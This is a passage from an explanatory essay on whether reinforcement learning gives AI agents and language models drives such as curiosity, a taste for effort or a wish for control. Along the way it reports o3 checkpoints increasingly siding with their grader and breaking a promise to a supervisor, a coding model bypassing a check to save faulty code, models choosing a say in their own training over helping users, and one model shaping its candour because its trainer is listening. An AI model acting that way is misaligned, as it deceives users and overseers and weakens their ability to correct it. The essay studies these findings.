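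Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these agents did something like Thompson sampling, in which an agent makes a random guess at each machine's payout, weighted by what it knows so far, and picks the machine with the highest guess. In the earlier example, half of its guesses for the new machine would be 1, so it would try that machine half the time even though the familiar one pays more on average. A network's estimates might vary in a similar way with small details of its history. The researchers have not shown that this happens. If it does, the agents explored because their estimates were unreliable, and an observer could have mistaken this for curiosity.

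### When training finds the reward

In their optimal reward experiments, Singh and colleagues searched thousands of possible rewards for the one that made an agent most successful. Zheng and colleagues automated this search in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their agent learned only from rewards produced by a second network. An outer learning process adjusted that network so that the agent would collect more task reward over a lifetime of many episodes.

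In one environment, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout each lifetime but moved between lifetimes. Although it was not programmed to reward novelty, the outer process learned a reward that encouraged the agent to search new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to it.

The inner agent explored because its own reward favoured exploring, as did Singh's simulated bird. But its reward changed once it had found the goal, unlike the bird's reward for neglected actions. There is less need for an outer process to create a drive that persists after it stops being useful if the process can use the agent's whole history.

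### Keys that open nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) examines how agents behave when something that coincided with reward in training no longer does. Some agents still acted competently but pursued the wrong goal, which the paper calls goal misgeneralization. For example, agents trained on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end usually ran past the coin when the researchers put it elsewhere.

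Another experiment used a maze with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened but nothing for picking up keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful, but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so half the keys were useless.

The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A corner of the screen displayed the keys an agent was carrying, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures. The researchers reported that agents earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training, but did not report how many useless keys the agents collected.

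Training had given the agents little reason to be selective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a later version of the task that shows why. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values only chests behaves much like one that also values keys, because both have reason to collect all three keys. With 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys are useless, and only the agent that values keys should make long detours for them.

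Detours also reduced the agents' discounted reward only slightly during training. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 100-step detour reduced the value of the next chest by about 10 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095).

### A drive or an untested habit?

The agents kept collecting keys when extra keys no longer raised their reward, as one would expect from a drive. But a drive also has to be stable, and this experiment could not show whether the behaviour would last. The agents had stopped learning before the test, and they had no memory to help them discover during an episode that spare keys were useless. Jensen's rats similarly had only one day to choose between the bar and the dish. Taylor's rats had 15 sessions and gradually turned to the free food.

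The agents may also have mistakenly expected every key to lead to a chest. Every key they picked up in training could open one, so an agent that wanted only chests could have treated each new key as a step towards another chest. To test this, researchers could keep training the agents in mazes with spare keys and track how many useless keys they collect over time. As with the lever that stops giving pellets, an agent that only expected keys to lead to chests should stop collecting useless keys sooner than an agent that valued the keys themselves.

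The CoinRun results suggest that such a habit can be easy to prevent. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go to the coin in the test. In another maze, agents learned to look for cheese in the top right corner. Agents trained with the cheese in various places near that corner still tended to head for the corner, unless the cheese had been spread over quite a large area. Training may need to include cases where the habit clearly conflicts with the reward.

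Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish pursuing a goal from following a fixed routine. It compares how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were seeking some goal with how likely it would be if the agent only reacted to what was in front of it. In a trial on artificial paths through a grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that a direct path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and about 7 per cent for a path that wandered until it met a memorized route by chance. The test could help show whether an agent was seeking keys, but not whether it sought them for their own sake or because it expected them to open chests.

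Sometimes there may be no single answer to what an agent values. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted its future reward. The critic's predictions were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, leaving the position its critic rated most highly. The agent behaved as if its goal was to move right, although its critic's predictions suggested a goal of reaching the wall.

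None of these experiments measured a liking for effort. The agents did extra work to collect keys, but apparently because the keys themselves attracted them. A closer equivalent of Jensen's experiment would put an open chest next to a locked one containing the same reward. An agent that had opened both kinds in training, and still fetched a key for the locked chest, would be working for a reward it could get without that work. Training on both kinds matters because an agent trained only on locked chests might ignore an open one as unfamiliar, just as a rat may avoid a new dish.

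### Language models that learn to please their grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pursue reward itself, or at least high scores from the automatic grader that evaluates its answers in training. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what users want, a model that seeks high scores behaves just like one that tries to do what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, which implied, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while users preferred double ones. They trained another copy on documents that implied the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking was

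gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the other party favours it

The parties must disagree. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might follow it because it assumed that users wanted the same thing. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in most tests.

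They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that did not include safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The models' tendency to side with one of these other parties over another changed much less.

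The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
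|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

None of the explanations that Højmark and colleagues checked adequately accounted for the change. These included the possibilities that later versions had learned more from the documents, or were more likely to recall them because they reasoned for longer.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the failure does not show that the o3 result was wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained by reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker.

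The o3 result bears on Turner's prediction that agents would mainly value things that accompanied reward, and reward itself only weakly. The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. But the measure does not distinguish between a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or keeping its options open. A model with a drive for control could therefore look like a reward-seeker as long as pleasing the grader helped it stay in control.

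Reward-seeking should also leave less room for other drives. A model that cared only about the grader's approval would stop exploring once it believed the grader no longer rewarded exploration. Højmark and colleagues note that their method could measure other dispositions, and exploration would be a natural choice. One copy of a model could learn from documents that the grader rewards looking through unfamiliar files before answering, and another that the grader penalizes it. If both copies looked through the same number of files, their exploration would seem not to depend on the reward they expected. The researchers would still have to check that the models remembered the documents while working, because o3 and the other models often failed to recall them in some tests.

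### How unrewarded habits spread

Training can make a habit more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose a model looks up extra information for half of its answers. It gets 60 per cent of those answers right and 50 per cent of the others, and earns a reward of 1 for each right answer. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its average reward, the share with extra information rises to 0.30/0.55, or 54.5 per cent, after one round and to 86 per cent after ten.

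Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 0.025 and the average reward is 0.55, and dividing the first by the second gives the increase of 4.5 percentage points. When the researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning, the equation's estimates closely matched how traits changed.

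Under the equation, the habit can spread without causing the reward. The model might look things up mainly when it is also reasoning carefully, and the reasoning might be what makes its answers right. Looking things up would then spread along with careful reasoning, as a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. A habit of asking for more access than a task requires could spread the same way. Neither habit would have to be a drive, because the model might drop it in tasks where it had not accompanied reward.

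Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to identify the training pressures behind such changes. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies these pressures so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to become dominant. To see why variety matters, suppose that training has 1,000 rounds, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind of task gets reinforced in 100 rounds, while a strategy that works in all ten gets reinforced in all 1,000.

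The same reasoning should apply to exploration and control, since gathering information and keeping access to tools help with many kinds of task. But varied training also includes tasks where there is nothing to find out. If needless investigation lowers the reward, a model that investigates only when it helps should do better than one that always investigates.

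## Which tasks language models choose

Whether varied training gives a language model a habit of exploring depends on what that training rewards. Outsiders know only in broad terms what the most capable models are rewarded for.

A language model is first trained on text prediction. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. If the model gave that word a probability of p, the penalty is −log₂ p, which is 2 bits for 0.25 and 1 bit for 0.5. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In the later stages, called post-training, the company typically trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning.

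Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the company trained the model on a "proprietary mix" of web pages, other datasets and text that other models generated. Post-training aimed to produce an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company does not publish the full set of rewards, which competitors could copy. Even the full set would not give a single number to compare with the model's behaviour, because each stage of training has its own objective.

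An experimenter can count a rat's pellets to see whether it gives any up, but with Claude, researchers have mostly had to offer choices and then ask what kind of training could have produced the answers.

### A tournament of tasks

Anthropic used a language model to write 3,600 tasks and kept only realistic ones. Most resembled everyday requests for help with code, writing or analysis. The other 430 included harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its choice. Researchers offered Mythos Preview two tasks at a time, told it the choice was entirely up to it, and asked it to complete the one it preferred.

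There are about 6.5 million possible pairs of 3,600 tasks, so Anthropic ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which matches tasks that have done about equally well so far. If every task took part in every round, this required 90,000 choices. The researchers used the results to give each task an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that the model chooses task A over task B is

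P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

so it would choose a task rated 100 points higher than another 64 per cent of the time.

A second language model scored each task on seven features. Difficulty, for example, ran from 0 for a one-word answer to 10 for research. Mythos Preview tended to prefer tasks that scored high on helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty. Its preferences correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any earlier Claude model in the comparison, and the correlation seemed to be stronger in more capable models. Only Mythos Preview's preferences had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, the freedom a task leaves the model.

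The highest-rated tasks included helping a worried owner understand a dog's blood test and describing, in the first person, whatever in an AI most resembles having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Among the lowest-rated were secretly wrecking a customer's car and writing a propaganda script against a religious minority.

The correlation with difficulty does not show that the model values effort, because difficulty also correlated 0.76 with novelty and 0.83 with complexity in this set of tasks. If novelty correlated 0.5 with the Elo ratings and difficulty had no influence of its own, difficulty would correlate 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38 with the ratings because difficult tasks tend to be novel.

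Inventing a language was among Mythos Preview's favourite tasks, so Anthropic tested variations on it. Inventing a system of music, mathematics or ecology was just as popular, but the language task lost much of its appeal when Anthropic reduced it to making a simple vocabulary list. The model therefore wasn't choosing these tasks for their connection with language. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. But a simple list is both less inventive and easier to make, so the result doesn't show whether inventiveness or difficulty mattered.

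The correlation with agency has a similar problem. A model that can choose its own topic can choose one it already prefers, such as the nature of AI. It might select tasks that offer this choice for their likely content, as Perdue's monkeys may have preferred to choose the order of their tasks because doing so got them a better order.

### Preferred tasks and helpful tasks

Anthropic repeated the tournament with different instructions. One version did not ask the model to carry out the task it chose, and another told it that other agents would do the tasks it left. Other versions asked for the most enjoyable, engaging or helpful task. The ranking by helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.48 with the original ranking, while the other new rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89.

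If the ratings follow a normal distribution, two rankings with a correlation of 0.48 put a random pair of tasks in the same order about 66 per cent of the time. For correlations of 0.73 to 0.89, the figure is 76 to 85 per cent. In one example, Mythos Preview chose developing an art experience about how an animal senses the world over designing a cheap water filter, although it described the filter as more useful.

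Since Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, the gap is evidence against the model just picking whatever helps people most. It does not show that the model gave up any reward, because the choices had no effect on training, and an instruction that the choice is "entirely up to you" may suggest that the questioner wants to hear about something other than helpfulness. Some of the gap may also be noise, which could be estimated by running the helpfulness tournament twice.

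### Emotion patterns inside the model

Anthropic also used emotion probes, which measure how closely a model's internal activity matches a pattern associated with a word such as "surprised". It took these measurements just before each model began its answer to a task, then compared them with the task's Elo rating.

| Model | Strongest positive correlation with preference | Strongest negative correlation |
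|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Surprised, +0.42 | Indifferent, −0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ecstatic, +0.62 | Compassionate, −0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Surprised and enraged, both +0.44 | Self-conscious, −0.61 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Awestruck, +0.50 | Indifferent, −0.61 |

Psychologists often describe emotions by arousal, which is high in both rage and ecstasy, and valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Arousal correlated with preference in all four models, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.43. The correlations for valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22, so preferred tasks did not consistently come with more pleasant patterns. Anthropic concludes that the models represent more engagement on the tasks they prefer, but not necessarily more positive emotion.

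The probes may partly reflect emotions in the requests. A message from a frightened pet owner expresses alarm, and a model needs to represent that alarm to answer well. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to pick the most helpful task, the word with the highest correlation was "desperate", at 0.48, perhaps because desperate people need help most. The researchers could check this by rewriting the requests in neutral language and measuring the patterns again.

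The emotion results don't depend on the model's self-reports, but they don't show where a preference came from, just as the scans of people waiting to make a choice don't. A model could show high arousal before a difficult problem because it learned from human writing that such problems are exciting.

### Changing one feature at a time

Anthropic later wrote families of tasks that differed in only one respect, to separate features that usually go together, and measured how often a model chose each task over a fixed set of others. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) compares that model with several others, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.

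The new test divides agency into two kinds. A model has outcome agency when it can decide the result, as when someone asks for a poem on any subject. It has method agency when the result is fixed but it can choose the method, as when someone wants a list in alphabetical order and doesn't mind how it is sorted. The test also measures generativity, which is how much a task calls for invention instead of reproducing known material.

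| Feature | Preference of Mythos 5.1 | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Generativity | Strong, and still rising at the highest level | Similar in Mythos 5 and Opus 5 |
| Outcome agency | Strong | Shared with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 |
| Method agency | Slight | Slightly higher than in earlier models |
| Difficulty | Slight, with a dislike of the hardest tasks | Clearer in Mythos 5, which disliked the hardest tasks less |
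| High stakes | Marked | Higher than in Mythos 5 and Opus 5, similar to Claude Sonnet 5 |

All the models preferred less harmful tasks, and this was the largest consistent effect. Preferences for invention and outcome agency were largely absent in models other than Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

When other features of the tasks were held constant, difficulty had only a slight effect on which tasks Mythos 5.1 chose. Mythos Preview's stronger preference for difficult tasks may therefore have been partly a preference for invention, though the two models could also have different preferences.

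The model's dislike of the hardest tasks counts against the idea that it values effort for its own sake, because valuing effort alone would not depend on the chance of success. The model may instead value success more after some effort, or like interesting problems that it can solve. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could make a task more laborious without making it harder, for example by asking for the same simple calculation on 500 numbers instead of five.

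Method agency, the freedom to choose how to do a task, comes closest to a liking for control because the model cannot use it to get a different result. It may still have a practical use, since it lets the model pick the approach most likely to work. A stricter test would let one copy of the model choose a method, then offer another copy two versions of the same task, one that prescribes that method and one that leaves the choice open. A preference for the open version would be harder to explain by the quality of the method.

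In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the November welfare assessment of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Control over its own situation

Choosing between two tasks doesn't require a model to give anything up. Anthropic also asked models to choose between being helpful and getting a change to their own circumstances, such as a say in how the company trains them. Anthropic calls these changes "welfare interventions". Some would give the model more control, while others would give it information or protect it from certain treatment.

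Mythos Preview chose a change to its own circumstances over a minor benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work, 59 per cent of the time. The rate rose to more than 80 per cent when the question began by introducing the questioners as Anthropic's model welfare team. When the alternative was to avoid a minor harm, such as helping someone write an insulting message, the model chose the change only 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic describes the model's preferences about its circumstances as emergent because it did not directly train the model to have them.

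Mythos Preview was 45 percentage points more likely than earlier models to choose having a say in its training, and 54 points more likely to choose having a say in its deployment. But the models did not value every form of control. The ability to end a conversation, which gives a model direct control over what happens next, was the least popular change. Across five models, it was chosen over minor helpfulness in only 23 per cent of trades, compared with 88 per cent for forming lasting relationships.

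The trades for Mythos 5.1 included larger benefits to users, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the other models. It chose the change in its circumstances in 25 per cent of trades against helpfulness, compared with 14 to 41 per cent for the other models. It almost never chose a change that meant letting someone suffer more than a brief annoyance. The changes it chose most often gave it information or a way to be heard, such as having Anthropic consult it about versions of itself without safeguards.

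Many of these choices were not obviously for the model's own sake. In 71 per cent of the responses that chose a change over helpfulness, Mythos 5.1 argued that the change might also be good for users. After Anthropic removed responses with this kind of reasoning, the rate of choosing a change fell from 25 to 13 per cent. Mythos 5's rate after filtering was also 13 per cent. Removing 71 per cent of the choices for a change would by itself have left about 7 per cent, so the filter probably also removed many responses that considered users and then chose helpfulness.

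The filter helps separate control that the model treats as a means to helping people from control it may value in itself. Consultation about versions without safeguards stayed popular after the filtering, but a say in deployment became less popular. The remaining 13 per cent doesn't measure terminal value, because a model can have a practical reason that it doesn't mention, or mention users to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

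These trades were also hypothetical, unlike the choices of people who gave up real money to keep a decision for themselves. When the model chose more control, no user lost help and the model gained no control.

### Ratings of motivation

A simpler way to study a model's preferences is to ask it how motivated it is to do a task. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave high ratings to many coding tasks and low ones to repetitive tasks such as counting to a billion. The type of task accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in ratings. When the researchers asked again, the new ratings correlated 0.88 with the old ones on average.

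In separate sessions, the researchers offered 1,500 pairs of tasks and told the models to choose one and do it. The larger the difference in ratings, the more likely a model was to choose the higher-rated task. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average, but when it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly. The models had no access to their earlier ratings, so they could not have been trying to match them.

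The researchers stopped each model after it chose a task, before it did any work. They measured performance separately, by giving the models tasks one at a time and having another language model grade the answers. Motivation ratings correlated between 0.33 and 0.41 with overall performance, so they accounted for about 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in performance. Higher ratings also went with longer answers, but the correlation was weaker.

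Ability could explain much of this relationship even if motivation doesn't affect performance. The set included physical tasks that a chatbot cannot do and illegal ones that it should refuse. A model may rate such tasks low because it can't or shouldn't do them, and the grader may mark its answers as incomplete for the same reason. Comparing only tasks that a model can do equally well would help rule this out.

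The models' ratings also partly matched people's expectations. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated 0.47 with expectations of humans and 0.39 with expectations of AI, although the two sets of expectations were not significantly related to each other. For example, people expected humans, but not AI systems, to want to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models rated their motivation to do this as high, although they cannot physically do it.

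Promising a model $1,000 for completing a task raised its motivation rating and made it more likely to choose that task. A chatbot has no use for the money, so the model seems to have responded as a person would. In four of the five models, threatening a loss raised the ratings more than promising a gain, which resembles the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

### Where the preferences could come from

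People usually avoid mental effort, so if Claude were imitating people in general, it should choose easy tasks more often. It could be imitating particular people, such as scientists or novelists who write about loving hard problems. But all the Claude models learned from human writing, and most did not share the strong preferences for invention and outcome agency. Imitation could explain this difference only if the newer models imitate a different kind of person, or imitate people better. Later training may have made that kind of person the default.

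Training a model to have a certain character could produce this preference for inventive tasks. If post-training includes many examples of a curious and thoughtful assistant, the model may also choose the tasks that such an assistant would enjoy. Anthropic found evidence of a similar effect in another behavior: Mythos Preview often expresses uncertainty about whether it has experiences. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, and often traced this uncertainty to examples written to shape the model's character. Applying the same method to the model's choice of inventive tasks would test this explanation directly.

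A preference for invention could be unintended. Anthropic notes that it is further from what training covers than a preference for harmless tasks. But a general character can affect choices that no training example mentions. If the reward favoured curious answers, the preference would have started out as something the designers rewarded, much like an exploration bonus.

A model may also choose what it expects the questioner to approve of. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour sharply according to what it believed its grader would reward, and Mythos Preview's answers about its circumstances shifted when the welfare team introduced itself. In an interview during its training, Mythos 5.1 said it would criticize Anthropic less openly because "the audience is also the trainer". Task preferences seem less sensitive to wording, since most of Mythos Preview's rankings agreed well. But the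 rankings could also agree because the model made the same guess about the questioner in every version, for example that Anthropic hopes to see interesting tastes. Researchers could test for such a guess with the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3, but with documents about whether graders prefer routine or inventive choices.

The remaining possibility is that reinforcement learning on difficult problems made such problems attractive, much as Eisenberger proposed for effort in animals. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and strengthen those that earn more than average. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a problem it solves half the time, about 0.05 for one it solves 95 per cent of the time and 0.01 for one it solves 1 per cent of the time. A model therefore learns most from problems that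 are hard but not too hard, which resembles Mythos 5.1's preference.

The resemblance could be a coincidence. Anthropic has not published its exact method, and in this kind of training the model usually works on the problems it is given and earns no reward for choosing among them. A liking for hard problems learned from solving them would have to carry over to choosing tasks. Automatic checks are also easiest to use on problems with a fixed answer, so the theory doesn't explain why invention and outcome agency attracted Mythos 5.1 more than difficulty did.

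Character training seems the most likely main source of these preferences, because it can explain why they include ethical dilemmas and AI introspection as well as mathematics. Running the task tournament on copies of a model from different stages of training would be better evidence than the finished model's choices. Anthropic has interviewed such copies of Mythos 5.1 about their circumstances, and found that their views settled early in post-training and stayed stable. If a preference for invention also appeared that early, later reinforcement learning could not have created it, but if the preference kept growing as the model practised hard problems, a learned drive would be more plausible.

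## Whether language models act on such preferences

If a language model's preference for inventive tasks works like a drive, the model should choose those tasks and also work harder, give something up or explore to satisfy the preference.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from one country or another. They used these choices to calculate a score for each outcome. The scores predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the calculation, so the stated preferences were consistent.

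Each model then entered a writing competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving 60 giant pandas if the model's essay won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another. The models also wrote grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the prizes.

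The researchers made other changes to the prompt in the same way, to check that the models could write better or worse.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed prompt produced the better text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to try as hard as possible | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

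The result for preferred outcomes is close to chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The models could have written better, because the plea to try harder produced clearly better writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Larger differences in preference did not improve the writing either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with no prize.

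*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a 2026 post about the experiment, concludes that people should assume these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do. It argues that disturbing preferences, such as valuing people from some regions far above others, are therefore probably not a safety concern.

A reader objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' writing. Also, when the models reasoned before answering, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the scenario at face value. The point about harmful outcomes is only partly convincing, because a model trained not to help with biological weapons may write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes anyone will build one.

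A model could also have a preference that doesn't affect the quality of its work. A doctor may like some patients more than others and still treat them all equally well. Similarly, training an assistant to do good work for every user could keep its preferences from affecting how well it works.

The prizes concerned people, animals and policies, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models value effort, exploration or control. In a more direct test, the prize would be a free choice of the next topic in one version of the prompt and a dull list to type out in the other. The test should include recent Claude models, which showed the strongest preferences for invention and outcome agency but were not in this experiment.

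### Giving up on large jobs

Nahum and colleagues also tried to change how hard models worked by adding a sentence or two before each task. Calling the task meaningless reduced effort and performance in all five models, while encouragement, promises and threats had mixed effects. Telling the models there was no point in trying hard reduced effort in much the same way, but that is close to an instruction to do less, so the models may simply have been obeying. In a separate test of 23 models on tasks that economists use to measure human effort, offering money did not affect performance.

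In another experiment, the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B had to install an automatic check that stops anyone from saving faulty code, fix any errors the check found, and then save its own work. It could instead cheat by bypassing the check, or give up. The researchers varied the number of errors in the code and ran the job 100 times with each number.

| Errors in the code | Runs in which the model gave up | Runs in which it gave up without editing any code | Runs in which it cheated |
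|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 25 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 33 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 22 |

More errors did not clearly lead to more cheating, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 19 percentage points. More errors did make the model much more likely to give up without attempting a repair. The model never worked out how long the repairs would take, so it may have been reacting only to the number of errors.

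This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model liked effort, but a promise of credit made a large difference. With 258 errors, the model started real repairs in 41 of 100 runs when the prompt promised credit for each error fixed, but in just one run when the prompt promised credit only for finishing the whole job. The model received no credit in either case. The promise may have worked as an incentive, or the model may have taken it to mean that a partial repair was worth doing. The second explanation would make the result similar to the effect of telling models to try harder.

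### Thinking longer than a problem needs

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they sometimes keep checking long after they have found the right answer. Ordinary training can produce this extra checking in at least two ways, so it does not necessarily mean that the models value effort.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, extra thinking does not reduce it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and another 500 words of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 98 to 98.1 per cent. The checking adds 0.001 to the average reward, so training favours it. If each word reduced the reward by 0.00001, the checking would subtract 0.005 and training would favour stopping. The extra thinking has instrumental value in the first case, even if it seems wasteful to a user who has to wait.

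A training rule can also favour length by accident. Group relative policy optimization, a common way to train reasoning models, is one of the methods that compare several answers to the same problem. Apart from a scaling factor shared by the whole group of answers, its original version changes each answer's probability according to

push = (reward − average reward of the group) / length of the answer

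Suppose one answer out of four is right and earns 1, so the average reward is 0.25. The rule divides by length, so a wrong answer of 500 words gets a push of −0.25/500 = −0.0005, and one of 5,000 words gets −0.00005. The longer answer is discouraged a tenth as strongly, so the model's wrong answers tend to grow longer. Among right answers, the rule favours short ones. Zichen Liu and colleagues described this bias in 2025 and proposed removing the division by length.

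A model that writes long wrong answers is still following its training, even though nobody intended to reward them. To find out whether it also values the effort, an experimenter could tell it that every extra word lowers its score. If the model then wrote less, the extra words were probably a means to a better score. If it kept writing long answers, it might value the effort, or it might be unable to control a habit. Offering it a choice between short and laborious tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness predicts that a liking for effort carries over to new tasks, whereas a habit of writing long answers need not affect which tasks the model chooses.

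### Brewing potions without pay

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models explore without a reward for learning. In its game, players brewed six potions by putting two or four ingredients in the right order. They practiced each potion twice, then spent 144 rounds brewing whichever they liked, and saw after each round whether the recipe had worked. They then took a surprise test on all the recipes.

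The 175 people in the comparison earned nothing extra for learning a recipe. The researchers ran each of five models 50 times. One of them, Centaur, was specifically trained on data from psychology experiments.

| Player | Successful rounds | Score on the six recipes in the test | Rounds spent on two-ingredient potions | Rounds repeating the last potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% |
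| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it again and again. Its median test score was 17 per cent, about what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Molinaro and colleagues measured the variety of each player's choices by their entropy, calculated with natural logarithms. It averaged 1.67 for people and 0.12 for GPT-5. People's choices were therefore about as varied as an even split among 5.3 potions (e^1.67), and GPT-5's about as varied as an even split among 1.1 (e^0.12).

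If successful brewing counts as the reward, GPT-5 did well. People gave up many successes to try other potions, as someone who values learning would. But they may have suspected a test was coming, or been bored with making the same potion. A model has no obvious reason to get bored, so GPT-5's repetition does not show that it would be uninterested in a problem it had not solved.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, learned almost every recipe without being told to, and its choices were nearly as varied as people's. It may have been curious, or it may have inferred from the practice rounds that the goal was to learn all the recipes. Telling it that there would be no test and that only successful brewing counted would help distinguish these explanations.

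The models date from 2025, and their settings may have mattered. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main experiment. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it made better use of a recipe it already knew, succeeding in 99 per cent of rounds, but it repeated the same potion even more often and its test score rose only to 32 per cent. Qwen3 32B explored more when it reasoned, repeating itself less. Gemini varied its choices more than people did.

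Molinaro and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a newer model, with a medium amount of reasoning, on the same kind of web page that people had used. It chose easy potions 93 per cent of the time and scored 18 per cent on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that had failed, so it was not just collecting easy successes.

Poor results can also depend on how the game is presented. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 7 to 45 per cent of rounds when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Its low score in the original game is therefore weak evidence about how much it values learning.

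Repeating a choice can also reduce a model's reward. In a second game, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and could switch when another kind became easier to collect. People often stuck with their first choice for too long, and GPT-5 did so even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. A general tendency to repeat earlier actions would explain the behavior in both this game and the potion game, though the behavior with the nets could also look like a drive to finish what one has started.

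### What counts as curiosity

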